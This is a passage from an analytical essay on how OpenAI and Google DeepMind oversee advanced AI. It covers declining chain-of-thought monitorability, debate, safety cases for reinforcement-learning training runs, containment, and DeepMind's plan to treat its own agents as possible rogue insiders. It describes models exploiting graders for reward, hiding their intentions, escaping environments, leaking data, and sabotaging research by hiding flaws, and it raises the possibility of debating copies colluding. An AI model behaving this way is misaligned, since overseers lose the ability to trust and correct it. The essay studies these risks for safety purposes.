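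Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Tomek Korbak had worked on finding the cause before OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues around the start of October. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they acted within the company's working norms. OpenAI says that they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it didn't dismiss them for raising concerns. The two sides agree about monitorability. OpenAI calls it a long-standing core of its research and says that preserving it needs a commitment from the whole industry, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends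 firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

The decline matters for the comparison with debate because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on the model writing its reasons down, whereas debate gives a second copy of the model an incentive to bring them up. If chains of thought become less informative, methods that don't depend on reading them should become more valuable. That is a reason to study debate further, but not evidence that it works on the long tasks OpenAI's agents now perform. Neither monitoring nor debate finds an error that no copy of the model has noticed.

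### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

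OpenAI's guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operational rules and investigations of incidents. The technical safeguards cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. In alignment training, AI agents and people search the training tasks for flaws that a model could exploit for reward, and developers adjust the graders to penalise such exploits. The automated graders should not see the chain of thought, so that models don't learn to hide their intentions (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). Containment means securing the isolated environments in which models train. Monitoring should catch known kinds of misbehaviour and automatically pause a run if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time.

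Repairing the training tasks is the part closest to OpenAI's 2022 plan, because it uses AI systems to correct the oversight signal. It works best where a flaw can be demonstrated, for example by showing that a model passed a coding test without solving the problem. OpenAI's guidelines offer less help with tasks where nobody can tell a good result from a bad one.

OpenAI's operational rules include something like a debate between people. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that another staff member must look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissent with an independent view of the risk. The team running the training must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

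The person writing the dissent may be in the same position as Bob, suspecting a flaw in a long argument but unable to locate it. In the original form of debate, such a complaint did not help him. Here, a single leader who finds the doubt serious enough can stop the run. Vague doubts can therefore also stop safe runs, which hurts a company in a commercial race. OpenAI tries to balance the commercial pressure by making the leaders in charge of a run answerable for its safety case in their performance reviews. The veto still depends on the judgement of the people who hold it, and they will be reading much the same argument as everyone else.

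These safety cases also have a narrower purpose than the one Buhl and colleagues sketched. OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. They are meant to prevent a model from causing harm during training and to reduce the chance that training produces a misaligned one. They don't require a limit on how often the finished model gives wrong answers, which was the central claim of the debate-based case.

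Anthropic's 2025 policy had a comparable requirement. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes it as calling for "an affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. This requirement would also not cover a mistaken research report written in good faith, since no model in the example pursued a misaligned goal.

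### How OpenAI's plan has changed

OpenAI still aims to build an automated researcher, with a target date of March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment team's original deadline. The earlier plans were for a system that would specifically do alignment research, and they treated evaluating its proposals as the main difficulty.

The safeguards around that goal have changed since 2022, when the plan relied almost entirely on human reviewers with AI help. By November 2026, OpenAI was describing four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm or alert people. It said it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relied heavily on isolating its models. Frontier models now train without live internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company can also stop further output from its research systems within 35 seconds of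 an order to do so.

These measures address a criticism that readers made of the first plan, and OpenAI learned some of them from its own failures. But most of them protect against an agent's actions, such as escaping from its environment or leaking data. An automated researcher can stay inside its environment, pass every monitor and still report a false conclusion, and containment does not stop people from acting on it. Code review is the part of OpenAI's current oversight most likely to catch such an error, but only if the error is in code and the reviewer can recognise it.

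### Google DeepMind's second line of defence

Google DeepMind has also put more effort into preparing for alignment to fail. In June 2026 it published a roadmap for that case, in which it treats its own AI agents as possible rogue insiders (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*). The roadmap develops the second line of defence from the April 2025 plan.

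Rohin Shah, that plan's first author, told Kahn that an agent could sabotage research through persuasion, by "presenting flawed results and hiding the flaws". Debate is better suited to catching this kind of deception than to catching honest mistakes. If one copy of a model knows that it has left a failed experiment out of its report, a second copy may recognise the omission and can win the debate by pointing it out, provided that the two don't collude. In the code reviewer example, the automated researcher isn't hiding anything that a second copy could expose.

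Google DeepMind has also continued its work on the first line of defence, with the debate protocols of 2025 and 2026 and the mathematics experiment of August 2026. It is the only one of the three companies whose recent research includes training a model through debate. The experiment doesn't show that Google uses debate to train or monitor the Gemini models it releases. It also used problems with known answers, whereas a company reading an automated researcher's report may learn the correct answer only after acting on the wrong one.
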